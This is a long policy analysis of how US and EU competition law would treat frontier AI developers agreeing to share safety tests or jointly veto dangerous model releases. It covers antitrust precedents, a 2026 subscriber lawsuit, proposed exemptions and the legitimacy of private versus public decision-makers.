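The main obstacle for developers is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The Supreme Court rejected this argument without deciding whether it was true. It held that the Sherman Act assumes competition is good, and that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

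The Court took a similar view in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, arguing that insurers who saw only the X-rays might refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The dentists lost under the rule of reason.

Felstead suggests that a court might treat AI more leniently, because the harm would be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developers. Competition gives companies little reason to prevent such harm, since customers aren't paying for the safety of strangers. This is the developers' best argument, but *Professional Engineers* partly answers it, since people who drive over a badly designed bridge did not hire the engineer either. The developers would have to persuade a court that the scale and permanence of an AI catastrophe make it a different kind of case.

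One federal appeals court has been more open to a safety defence. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, chiropractors challenged the association's rule that doctors should not work with them. The court held in 1983 that the association could defend the boycott if its main motive was a genuine and reasonable concern for patients and nothing less restrictive would have worked. The association still lost, partly because it could not show that educating the public would have failed.

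Developers defending a veto under that legal test would have to explain why a less restrictive measure would not be enough. In the running example, a sound shared test cuts the chance of the harmful action from 58% to 11% even if every developer stays free to act. The developers could reply that 11% is far too high for a catastrophe, and that requiring four of five votes would cut the chance of the harmful action to 0.28% even without a better test. That reply is reasonable, but to accept it, a court would have to trust probabilities that nobody has measured for real developers.

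### Boycotts and private safety standards

A veto works only if a developer that ignores it faces consequences. If the others cut that developer off from customers or suppliers, they risk a second kind of claim, for a group boycott.

*Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) concerned dress makers who agreed not to sell to shops that stocked cheap copies of their designs. Their guild employed inspectors, held hearings and fined members that broke its rules. The Supreme Court condemned the scheme and upheld the FTC's refusal to hear evidence about the harm that copying did. One of its objections was that the guild was an "extra-governmental agency" with its own courts. A court could view an agreement among five developers, with an evaluator, bonds and a voting procedure, in much the same way.

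*Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959) extended this protection to a single small business. Klor's, a household appliance shop in San Francisco, alleged that the department store next door had persuaded ten national manufacturers and their distributors to stop supplying Klor's or to charge it more. The defendants answered that shoppers could buy appliances from hundreds of other shops nearby. The Court held that a group boycott was unlawful even if it ruined only one small merchant.

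*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) narrowed the per se rule. A cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops expelled a member without a hearing, and the member lost its share of the group's discounts. The Court held that an expulsion is illegal per se only if the group has market power or controls something a rival needs in order to compete. Developers could therefore probably expel a member from a voting group under the rule of reason, unless membership was the only way to get a safety certificate that customers or suppliers demanded.

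Several antitrust cases have involved safety certificates. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), Radiant Burners made a gas heater that twice failed to win the American Gas Association's seal of approval. The company alleged that the tests were not objective, that its competitors influenced them, and that gas companies in the association refused to supply gas for heaters without the seal. The Supreme Court held that these allegations described a per se violation. The situation would be very similar if cloud companies refused to rent computers to a developer because its model had failed a test influenced by its rivals.

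*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows how easily competitors can misuse a sound standard. Hydrolevel made a safety device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the market leader sat on the society's boiler committee and helped draft an inquiry to the committee about such devices. The committee's chairman wrote a reply suggesting that Hydrolevel's type was unsafe, and the market leader's sales staff showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable even though the society had neither approved the reply nor gained from it. An evaluator that lets one developer's staff interpret another's test results runs the same risk.

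*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a new plastic pipe for electrical wiring that needed approval in a fire-safety code many local governments adopted as law. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the plastic pipe, and they won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying exempt from antitrust law, because the association was a private body whose members had a financial stake in the result. It also said that private safety standards can help competition when they reflect expert judgement and the procedure keeps out biased members. A vote among five AI companies would have trouble meeting that condition, because every voter competes with the company that made the proposal.

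### Four designs

Applied to the five developers, these cases suggest a ranking of legal risk.

Sharing test results carries the least antitrust risk. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against box makers who told each other what they were charging particular customers, because the exchange kept prices steady. Results on whether a model can help make a virus are much less useful for fixing prices. They could still reveal an unannounced product or its launch date, so the evaluator should remove such details. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

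A common standard that each developer may ignore is almost as safe legally. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by an oil-well equipment maker that had waited a long time for the institute to certify its product. Buyers were free to choose uncertified equipment, and the institute had not pressured them. The legal risk rises if developers press each other, or their customers, to follow the standard. The harmful action would go ahead 11% of the time if all five developers followed a standard that set the bar at 1, and 34% of the time if two ignored it.

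Separate contracts with one auditor are much riskier. *Interstate Circuit* suggests that a court could still infer a single agreement if each developer signs because the others are signing. Felstead thinks developers would have an arguable case for the rule of reason if an independent auditor used objective tests and had no discretion over the result. The clause that makes one company stop because another's model has failed is harder to defend.

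The developers could drop that clause with a fairly small loss of safety. Suppose each developer's model gets its own test, the tests make independent errors, and each one catches 80% of harmful actions. If a developer has to stop only when its own model fails, the harmful action goes ahead 15% of the time, compared with 12% when one failed test stops everyone. Without the clause, the arrangement would look more like ordinary product certification than a joint limit on output.

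A binding veto is the riskiest of the four, because each company promises to obey its rivals' vote on whether it may sell a product or give it away. Whether the vote requires a majority or unanimity makes little legal difference, since the restraint comes from the promise to obey it. Limiting the veto to dangerous weights restrains less output than a general pause would. But free weights also compete with the hosted models that the voters sell, so a plaintiff could easily argue that a vote against publishing them had a commercial motive.

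Developers would have the best chance of avoiding the per se rule if they presented the veto as a necessary part of a larger joint project. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), two retailers that built neighbouring stores on a shared site had agreed not to sell each other's kinds of goods. A federal appeals court applied the rule of reason because the agreement had made the project possible. Developers could similarly argue that none of them would open its models to joint testing unless the others agreed to act on the results. The 2025 exchange of tests between OpenAI and Anthropic weakens this argument because it went ahead without any veto.

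| Design | Harmful action goes ahead | Likely legal test | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test results | 11% | Rule of reason | Low |
| Common standard each may ignore | 11% if all follow it, 34% if two do not | Rule of reason | Low, unless members pressure others |
| One auditor that can pause everyone | 12% | Uncertain | High |
| Binding vote, four of five | 0.28% | Probably per se | Very high |

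The percentages come from different assumptions about testing, so small differences between them mean little. If the developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure for the binding vote rises to 4.7%. The first two rows also assume that developers want to avoid harm and take the evidence seriously. A voluntary scheme does not stop a company that would publish for profit despite a bad test result.

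### Why effective features are also evidence

Felstead's point that the features of an effective pause also help to prove an agreement applies to each of them:

| Feature | Why the pause needs it | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | No developer will stop unless it expects the others to stop | As the promise between rivals |
| Notice of a failed test | The others have to know when to stop | As communication about each other's output |
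| Verification | A company could secretly carry on | As a way for rivals to police the agreement |
| Penalties | Breaking the promise would otherwise pay | As proof that the limits were binding |

Conditional commitments make this worse, because a developer whose promise depends on the other four can't plausibly claim to have decided alone. Courts also look for conduct that would make no business sense unless rivals did the same, and giving up months of sales to an open competitor usually fits that description.

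If the developers removed these features on legal advice, the pause would depend on goodwill. If they kept them, the pause might still be unenforceable, because courts refuse to enforce a contract that itself violates the Sherman Act. A developer that broke the agreement could argue that the agreement was illegal when the others tried to collect its bond. If the evaluator already held the money, the developer might sue to get it back.

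The risk of being sued might also keep a developer from joining a scheme that it could probably defend in court. Felstead expects a developer's lawyers to worry about years of litigation, follow-on class actions and state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

### A veto aimed at a non-member

Members of a voting group may want to stop a sixth developer that stays outside it, and the most effective way would be to deny it computing power. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, rent out computers on a large scale.

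Suppose the five developers vote against publishing a type of model, the sixth announces that it will publish anyway, and the members persuade the main cloud companies to stop serving it. This resembles *Klor's*, with computing power in place of household appliances. It also meets both conditions in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, since the group is powerful and the outsider can't compete without the computing power. The sixth developer never agreed to the rules, so the members could not even argue that it had accepted the risk. A court would be more likely to condemn this arrangement than any other considered here.

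The members' best defence would be that they acted only to prevent a catastrophe and would have restored access as soon as the danger passed. But in *Fashion Originators' Guild*, the Court would not hear evidence about the wrong the boycott was meant to stop.

A cloud company has more freedom when it acts alone. *United States v. Colgate* (1919) lets a business choose its own customers, so a provider could adopt and enforce its own rule against training dangerous models for open release. If it had a dominant position and used the rule to protect its own AI products, it could still face a claim under section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers monopolisation. The five developers could also publish the result of their vote and let each provider decide how to respond, as long as they did not ask for a particular response.

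### Buist v. Anthropic

*Buist v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over the September 2026 slowdown proposals, may give the first indication of how a court sees these questions. Four chatbot subscribers filed it on September 18 in the federal court for the Northern District of California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs come from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

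The plaintiffs allege that the four companies breached section 1 by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They argue that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

Almost all the plaintiffs' evidence is public. According to Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and their complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Dario Amodei's essay of September 12 as the offer, and the supportive replies from Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow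 waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this sequence proves the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

*Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026) reports that the subscribers also rely on the July statement by AI company employees, which refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They read this to mean that the companies knew competition was preventing a slowdown and agreed to get around it.

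The plaintiffs object only to a private agreement made without government authority. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that any company may slow down by itself and that companies may jointly ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Accepting joint requests is sensible, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that competitors may lobby together even for laws that would hurt their rivals.

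Their best argument is that an unlawful agreement doesn't have to be secret or signed. As in *Interstate Circuit*, several competitors received a proposal that made commercial sense only if most of them accepted it. Their most useful evidence is Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work, because it suggests private contact as well as public statements.

The companies' best defense is that agreeing with an opinion is different from agreeing to act. The replies to Amodei were too vague to bind anyone, and the weeks of joint work may have been about testing, which courts would judge more leniently. Even if there was an agreement, the subscribers would have to show how much better their chatbots would have been without it.

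The companies seem to have the stronger argument, although Lehane's remark could be enough for the case to survive an early motion to dismiss. On October 3, the suit was still at the complaint stage and no court had certified a class (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

If the companies win by denying that they ever agreed to slow down, their win would do little to protect a joint veto. Five developers with a signed voting agreement could not deny that they had agreed, so they would have to rely on the much weaker defence that their agreement was reasonable.

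## Legal routes to a lawful joint decision

Developers that want a joint veto could first seek legal protection rather than risk an unfavorable ruling under the Sherman Act. They have six possible routes, from a statement by the antitrust agencies to a law that orders the pause itself. The weaker routes are enough for joint testing, but a binding vote needs one of the stronger ones.

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver in September 2026 and wanted governments only to permit safety talks between competitors, not to join them. The antitrust agencies cannot grant a full waiver by themselves, because customers and state attorneys general could still sue even if the agencies promised not to.

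### Guidance and review letters

The lightest protection is published guidance on what antitrust agencies consider lawful. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that companies were reluctant to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies responded with a joint statement that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing.

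Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recommends a similar statement on AI. It cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from even discussing how to counter distillation. But it argues that such guidance would not be enough, because companies remained uncertain after the 2014 statement until Congress passed a law 20 months later. Its authors helped develop the bill they recommend, so they have a stake in this conclusion, but they are right that guidance would not prevent lawsuits by states or private parties.

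In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests reinstating them with explicit protection for AI safety research. Restoring the old text unchanged would do little for the five developers, because its safe harbour for joint research required at least three comparable research efforts outside the collaboration, and no safe harbour covered agreements that are illegal per se.

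In 2026 the two agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines. Felstead reports that several submissions asked them to protect safety work among AI companies. RAND and the Mercatus Center's Alden Abbott were among those who asked for AI guidance, according to Just Security. By August, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security, and antitrust experts were still calling for it in mid-November.

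A company can submit a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Both procedures often take months, although in March 2020 the agencies promised to answer urgent questions about COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A similar promise for AI safety would make these procedures much more useful.

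A favourable letter covers only the conduct the company described, and the department can change its mind. The department normally publishes the request and its answer, so a letter suits a standing agreement better than a secret discovery. The five developers could usefully ask about their contracts with a common evaluator before signing them. They would probably not get a favourable answer about a binding veto.

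### Two existing statutes

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research more firmly, because courts must apply it in private lawsuits too. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the agencies within 90 days of signing, a plaintiff who wins can collect only actual damages. In the earlier example of chatbot subscribers who lose $240 million, the companies would owe that amount instead of $720 million.

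Joint safety tests could qualify, but Just Security points out that the process suits formal contracts, while researchers often need to call a counterpart at another company the same day. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict output, so a veto would not qualify. Felstead proposes an amendment that would allow such restrictions if they responded to a specific danger, had a time limit and were open to review. Even then, the developers would have to win under the rule of reason, and a court might still refuse to count safety as a benefit.

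The Defense Production Act offers more protection without any new legislation. Section 708 lets the president bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement that serves national defence. It works in four steps:

1. The president finds a condition that may pose a direct threat to national defence.
2. A government official calls the companies together and chairs the meetings.
3. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General finds that nothing less harmful to competition would do.
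4. The government actively supervises the companies as they carry it out.

Companies that keep to the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust suits. The agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. That agreement took about three months, from the first public meeting in May to completion in August.

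That agreement was meant to get more goods to hospitals, while a veto would hold a product back. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the argument would be easiest to make for a model that is good at cyber attacks, though opponents could still challenge it in court. The bigger obstacle is that only the government can start the process, and it can let the agreement lapse. But if an administration became seriously worried about a particular model, this would probably be the fastest way to make a joint refusal lawful.

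### The Schiff-Banks bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill that would exempt some AI safety agreements from antitrust law, and four members of the two parties led it across both chambers. The sponsors presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese distillation. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* goes much further. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or development of AI in order to reduce any of six risks:

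- theft, distillation or weaponisation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee an AI system or shut it down
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
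- weak security that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries

A vote against publishing weights that help people make a virus would easily fit this list. An age limit on models used for AI research would also fit if the developers could show that self-improvement created a substantial risk of one of the other harms.

The bill treats sharing information and agreeing to a delay differently:

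| | Sharing information or assistance | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice to the Justice Department beforehand | Not required | Required |
| Company must prove good faith and exclusive purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Clause ruling out boycotts, price-fixing and market division | Applies | Does not apply |

The notice must describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill requires neither the department's approval nor a waiting period, so developers could act on the day they gave notice. It is less clear how notice would work for a standing veto, since the developers would sign the agreement before they knew which models it would stop. They would be safest giving notice of the voting agreement and then of each refusal. The government would have to keep the notices confidential, which would protect dangerous details but could leave customers unaware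 that their chatbot's maker had agreed to a delay.

An action has an "exclusive purpose" if no more than an insubstantial part of it serves any other purpose. A developer that voted to block a competitor's release of free weights partly to protect its own sales would lose the exemption. Each company has to prove its own purpose on the balance of probabilities. If each of the five had an independent 90% chance of succeeding, the chance that all five succeed would be 59%. Sealed votes with written reasons, kept by the evaluator, would be useful evidence of purpose.

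The exemption is also an affirmative defence, so the company has to raise and prove it after someone sues. Subscribers could still bring a case like *Buist v. Anthropic*, and the defence might not end it early, because a company's motives are usually a disputed question of fact. The developers would probably win more often than they would now, but they would still bear the cost of litigation.

The Attorney General could seek an injunction against a delay by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. This safeguard is sensible, since a badly designed pause could increase those risks. A long pause, for example, might let Chinese developers overtake American ones. But nothing in the bill lets the Attorney General stop a dangerous release that the developers have approved.

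The most worrying gap is in the boycott clause, which excludes boycotts from the information-sharing exemption but does not mention the exemption for delays. The delay exemption also isn't limited to a company's own models. If the five developers and the main cloud companies cut off a sixth developer's computing power, as in the earlier example, they could argue that they had agreed to limit the training of dangerous AI. Courts usually read antitrust exemptions narrowly, so the argument might fail. But Congress should extend the clause if it wants to forbid such boycotts, or at least give the outsider a hearing if it wants to allow them.

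*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists endorsements from Google and safety groups such as Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute. The bill had made little visible progress by late August, when the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026) still listed the House version's last action as its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

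An antitrust exemption could pass faster as part of a larger bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that earlier in the year, before further negotiations, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. The exemption had not become law when Gold wrote in mid-September.

### Suspicion of an exemption

Antitrust enforcers have not welcomed the idea. Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that the department wanted America to be an AI giant but did not want companies to break the rules on collaboration (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He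 was giving a personal opinion and noted that President Trump would set federal AI policy (Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026)). But Ferguson had dissented from the decision to withdraw the old guidelines, so he may be more open to guidance.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. In business, a moat is a barrier against competitors. The Schiff-Banks bill would not by itself create one, since it imposes no duties on new companies and would protect small developers too. But the suspicion of moat-digging is reasonable as long as the bill might allow a boycott of outsiders.

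The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts in November whether agreements to slow AI needed special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption and many wanted guidance, but it gives no vote counts. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that excusing a loss of competition for safety would soon lead to excusing it for other social goals, and preferred guidance because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it. A third opposed an exemption, arguing that governments should regulate frontier AI directly.

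These are good reasons to keep any exemption narrow. But the experts' preferred remedy, agency guidance, mainly helps with testing and information sharing. Private subscribers brought the *Buist* case, and no agency guidance could have stopped them. Accepting a veto could mean giving up revenue now and risking triple damages later, so a company is unlikely to do it based on guidance that the next administration can withdraw.

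In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse and argue for structured safety talks without one. Such talks would still leave each developer free to publish.

### A law that requires the pause

The strongest protection is a law that specifies when developers must stop, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Developers would not need to prove their motives, and any that did not want to pause would still have to comply.

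The protection covers only what the law requires. Suppose the speed limit that Amodei proposed became law and required companies to wait 60 days before using a new model for AI research. If the five developers agreed among themselves to wait 120 days, the last 60 would be a private restraint, with the usual legal risk. The same would be true if the law left companies to negotiate exceptions with each other.

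A state could also require a pause. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid a California programme that limited raisin sales, because the state itself had imposed the limits. But a state cannot hand the decision to the industry without actively supervising it. North Carolina let a board of mostly dentists regulate dentistry, and the board told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Court held that the board had no antitrust immunity because the state did not actively supervise it. If California let the five developers vote on each other's models, state officials would need real power to overrule them.

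| Route | Time needed | Protection for a binding veto | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Up to the agencies | At most a promise not to sue | Private and state suits |
| Business review letter | Often months | At most a statement that the Justice Department does not intend to sue | Private and state suits |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Notice within 90 days of signing | None | All limits on output |
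| Defense Production Act | About three months in 2020 | A defence, if the government supervises | Anything outside the agreement |
| Schiff-Banks bill | Congress has to pass it | A defence, if each company proves its purpose | Cost of lawsuits, and injunctions |
| Law requiring the pause | Congress or a state has to pass it | Full | Anything beyond what the law requires |

The developers could start with the routes already open to them, by asking for a review letter on joint testing and giving notice of the venture under the research Act. They could still seek an exemption for the veto.

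### European Union law

None of these American routes protects a company from EU competition law, which applies to foreign companies if their agreement affects the European market. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include limits on production and technical development. A joint veto could limit both. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks this rule up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the prohibited agreement is void.

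The third paragraph of Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
4. The companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

This gives developers a clearer way to argue for safety than American law does. They could argue that safer AI is technical progress, and that their own users would be among the people a catastrophe harmed. Proving that the veto was indispensable would be harder, because a court could ask why shared tests were not enough. A narrow veto would meet the last condition more easily than a broad one. If the five agreed only to withhold dangerous weights, they would still compete with their hosted models, whereas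 a general pause by nearly every frontier developer would leave little competition in new models.

Companies have to assess these conditions themselves because the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Constantin notes that the EU's only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions. In April 2020 it sent a comfort letter to a group of medicine makers that wanted to cooperate to prevent shortages in hospitals. The developers could ask for a similar letter about a joint veto, but the Commission does not have to answer, and its informal guidance does not bind national courts.

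## Who has the right to decide

Even if a joint veto were lawful, people outside the five companies could ask why those companies should decide for them. How well a group decides is a separate question from whether others have reason to accept its authority. In the running example, letting the tallest of the five chief executives decide alone would cut the chance of the harmful action from 58% to 16%, but height gives nobody a right to decide. An elected government whose typical error was twice a developer's would approve the harmful action 31% of the time if it relied only on its own estimate, yet its citizens might still have better reason to obey it than to obey the executive.

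Political theorists call this second quality legitimacy. It also matters in practice, because a developer that rejects the group's authority is more likely to leave, and a government that does so is more likely to overrule the group.

### Consent, procedure, results and the people affected

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy in work on the European Union. Input legitimacy comes from people's consent and participation, usually through elections. Output legitimacy comes from results that serve the people. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* adds "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether the decision-making procedure is effective, open, accountable and inclusive. *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) argues that a good procedure is indispensable but can't replace consent or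 results. By that argument, five companies that don't represent the public could not make up for it by following a good procedure.

Good results can justify some unelected power. In *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, Moravcsik and Sangiovanni note Scharpf's point that every advanced democracy delegates decisions, for good reasons, to bodies such as constitutional courts and central banks. But unlike AI companies, these bodies get their powers from a constitution or an elected legislature.

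A further criterion is the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). The main difficulty is working out who they are, because that depends on what is decided, which in turn depends on who takes part. If the developers keep a model's weights private, a farmer in Peru may notice nothing, but if they publish the weights, the same farmer could die in an epidemic that the model helped to start.

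The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the all-affected principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which often means nearly everyone. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't set the boundaries of a voting group, which was its original purpose. The objection is weaker for a catastrophic AI risk, where the right boundary may be the whole world. Even so, nobody can ask 8 billion people about each release.

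The principle also doesn't settle how much say each person should get. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses weighting votes by how much each voter has at stake. Suppose publishing a model's weights would save 10,000 patients but raise everyone's risk of death by one in a million, which means about 8,000 expected deaths. If people voted in their own interest and had equal votes, the rest of the world would easily outvote the patients. If votes were proportional to stakes, the patients would win by 10,000 to 8,000. But calculating each voter's stake requires agreement on how dangerous the release would be, which is usually the point in dispute.

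### Four kinds of decision-maker

| | Who has consented? | How open is the procedure? | Who else has a say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private consortium | Its members | As open as the members choose | Nobody, unless the members invite them |
| Evaluator with a veto | The companies that hired it, or a legislature if a law appoints it | Potentially very open, if it publishes its standards | Nobody directly |
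| National authority | That country's citizens, through elections | It depends on the law | Foreigners have none |
| International body | Governments | It depends on the treaty | Most people, but only through their governments |

**A private consortium** of the five companies would not be representative, even if their leaders voted together, because no one elected any of them. *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has acknowledged that "no one" elected him.

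A consortium would therefore have to rely mainly on good results, and its results would look better than they were if people counted only disasters. Under the four-of-five rule, with independent errors and equal numbers of good and harmful proposals, the group would wrongly block about 65 actions for each one it wrongly approved. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would still wrongly block about 4.5 for each wrongful approval. Patients who miss a treatment because of a wrongful refusal are affected as much as the victims of a wrongful approval, though they may never know they missed one.

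Self-interest can add to these refusals without anyone lying, because free weights compete with the models the developers sell. If this led all five developers to underestimate the value of publishing by 0.5, they would block a good release worth +1 in 49% of cases instead of 18%. Wrongful approvals would fall from 0.28% to 0.01%, so the group would seem more careful to an outsider who saw only the approvals.

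An independent evaluator with no competing product could be given a veto, but its independence wouldn't give it the right to decide. If it were as accurate as one developer and could veto actions that at least four of the five developers had approved, the share of good actions blocked would rise from 18% to 31%. People would have more reason to accept its veto if a legislature had appointed the evaluator, set its standards and kept the power to replace it, as legislatures do with many technical agencies.

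Karpf argues that monitoring inside companies does not work without the government behind it. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, work inside banks because the law requires it. Karpf also expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff around them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Paying them more would help, but would still leave open who authorised them.

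**A national authority** could decide. Voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly, and courts can check whether it has followed the law. But the United States has only about 4% of the world's population, so an American authority that approved publishing dangerous model weights would expose the other 96% to a risk they had no chance to vote on.

A public body doesn't necessarily follow an open procedure, either. After finalising its voluntary testing framework in August 2026, the White House would not even say who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the text that month under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group complains that the executive branch is choosing which companies can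 release products, and which customers get access, without oversight from Congress.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's October 30 letter, which withheld all 30 records, or 60 pages. One record is the seven-page framework, and 28 are messages to AI companies identifying the "trusted partners" that could use a model before its release. The government said disclosure could cause grave damage to national security and that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

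AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* points out that only the participating companies would know the details. The companies under review would know more about the rules than the public the rules are meant to protect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), written on behalf of more than two dozen groups from the left and right, argues that secrecy also makes it harder for Congress to write a better system. In June, the administration also reportedly told the federal body that tests frontier models to stop publishing reports on their capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

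Some of this secrecy may be justified. Developers could train their models to pass a published test, and a detailed report on how a model attacks computers might help criminals. But an attacker gains little from knowing who makes the decision, how long it takes or how a company can appeal. Whether to name trusted partners is a harder question, since they could become targets. But early access to a powerful model gives these partners a commercial advantage, so the government should at least publish the criteria for choosing them.

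**An international body.** In July 2026 Sam Altman proposed an international forum on AI, though SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that enforcement was an open question. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes a September interview in which Amodei said that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company. He suggested "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, but said it would take years.

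A body limited to democracies would leave out China's 1.4 billion people. Admitting China would bring in a government its people can't vote out. If every state had one vote, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have as much say as India. These objections aren't decisive, because most of the world would otherwise have no say at all. But an international body would represent people much less directly than they might assume from its name.

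Another advantage is that rivals might believe it. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player will settle for less if it doubts the others. Suppose there are five developers, and a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each, racing is worth 4, and slowing down while anyone else races is worth nothing. A developer should then slow down only if it sees at least a 40% chance that all four others will, which requires about 80% confidence in each. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators who are engaged by the labs and use the labs' own risk thresholds can't give a rival government that confidence.

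### Should companies decide in the meantime?

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on who should decide. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, OpenAI published a report stating that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards, and that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one lab or company. The next day, Anthropic called for leading labs to develop a way to pause together.

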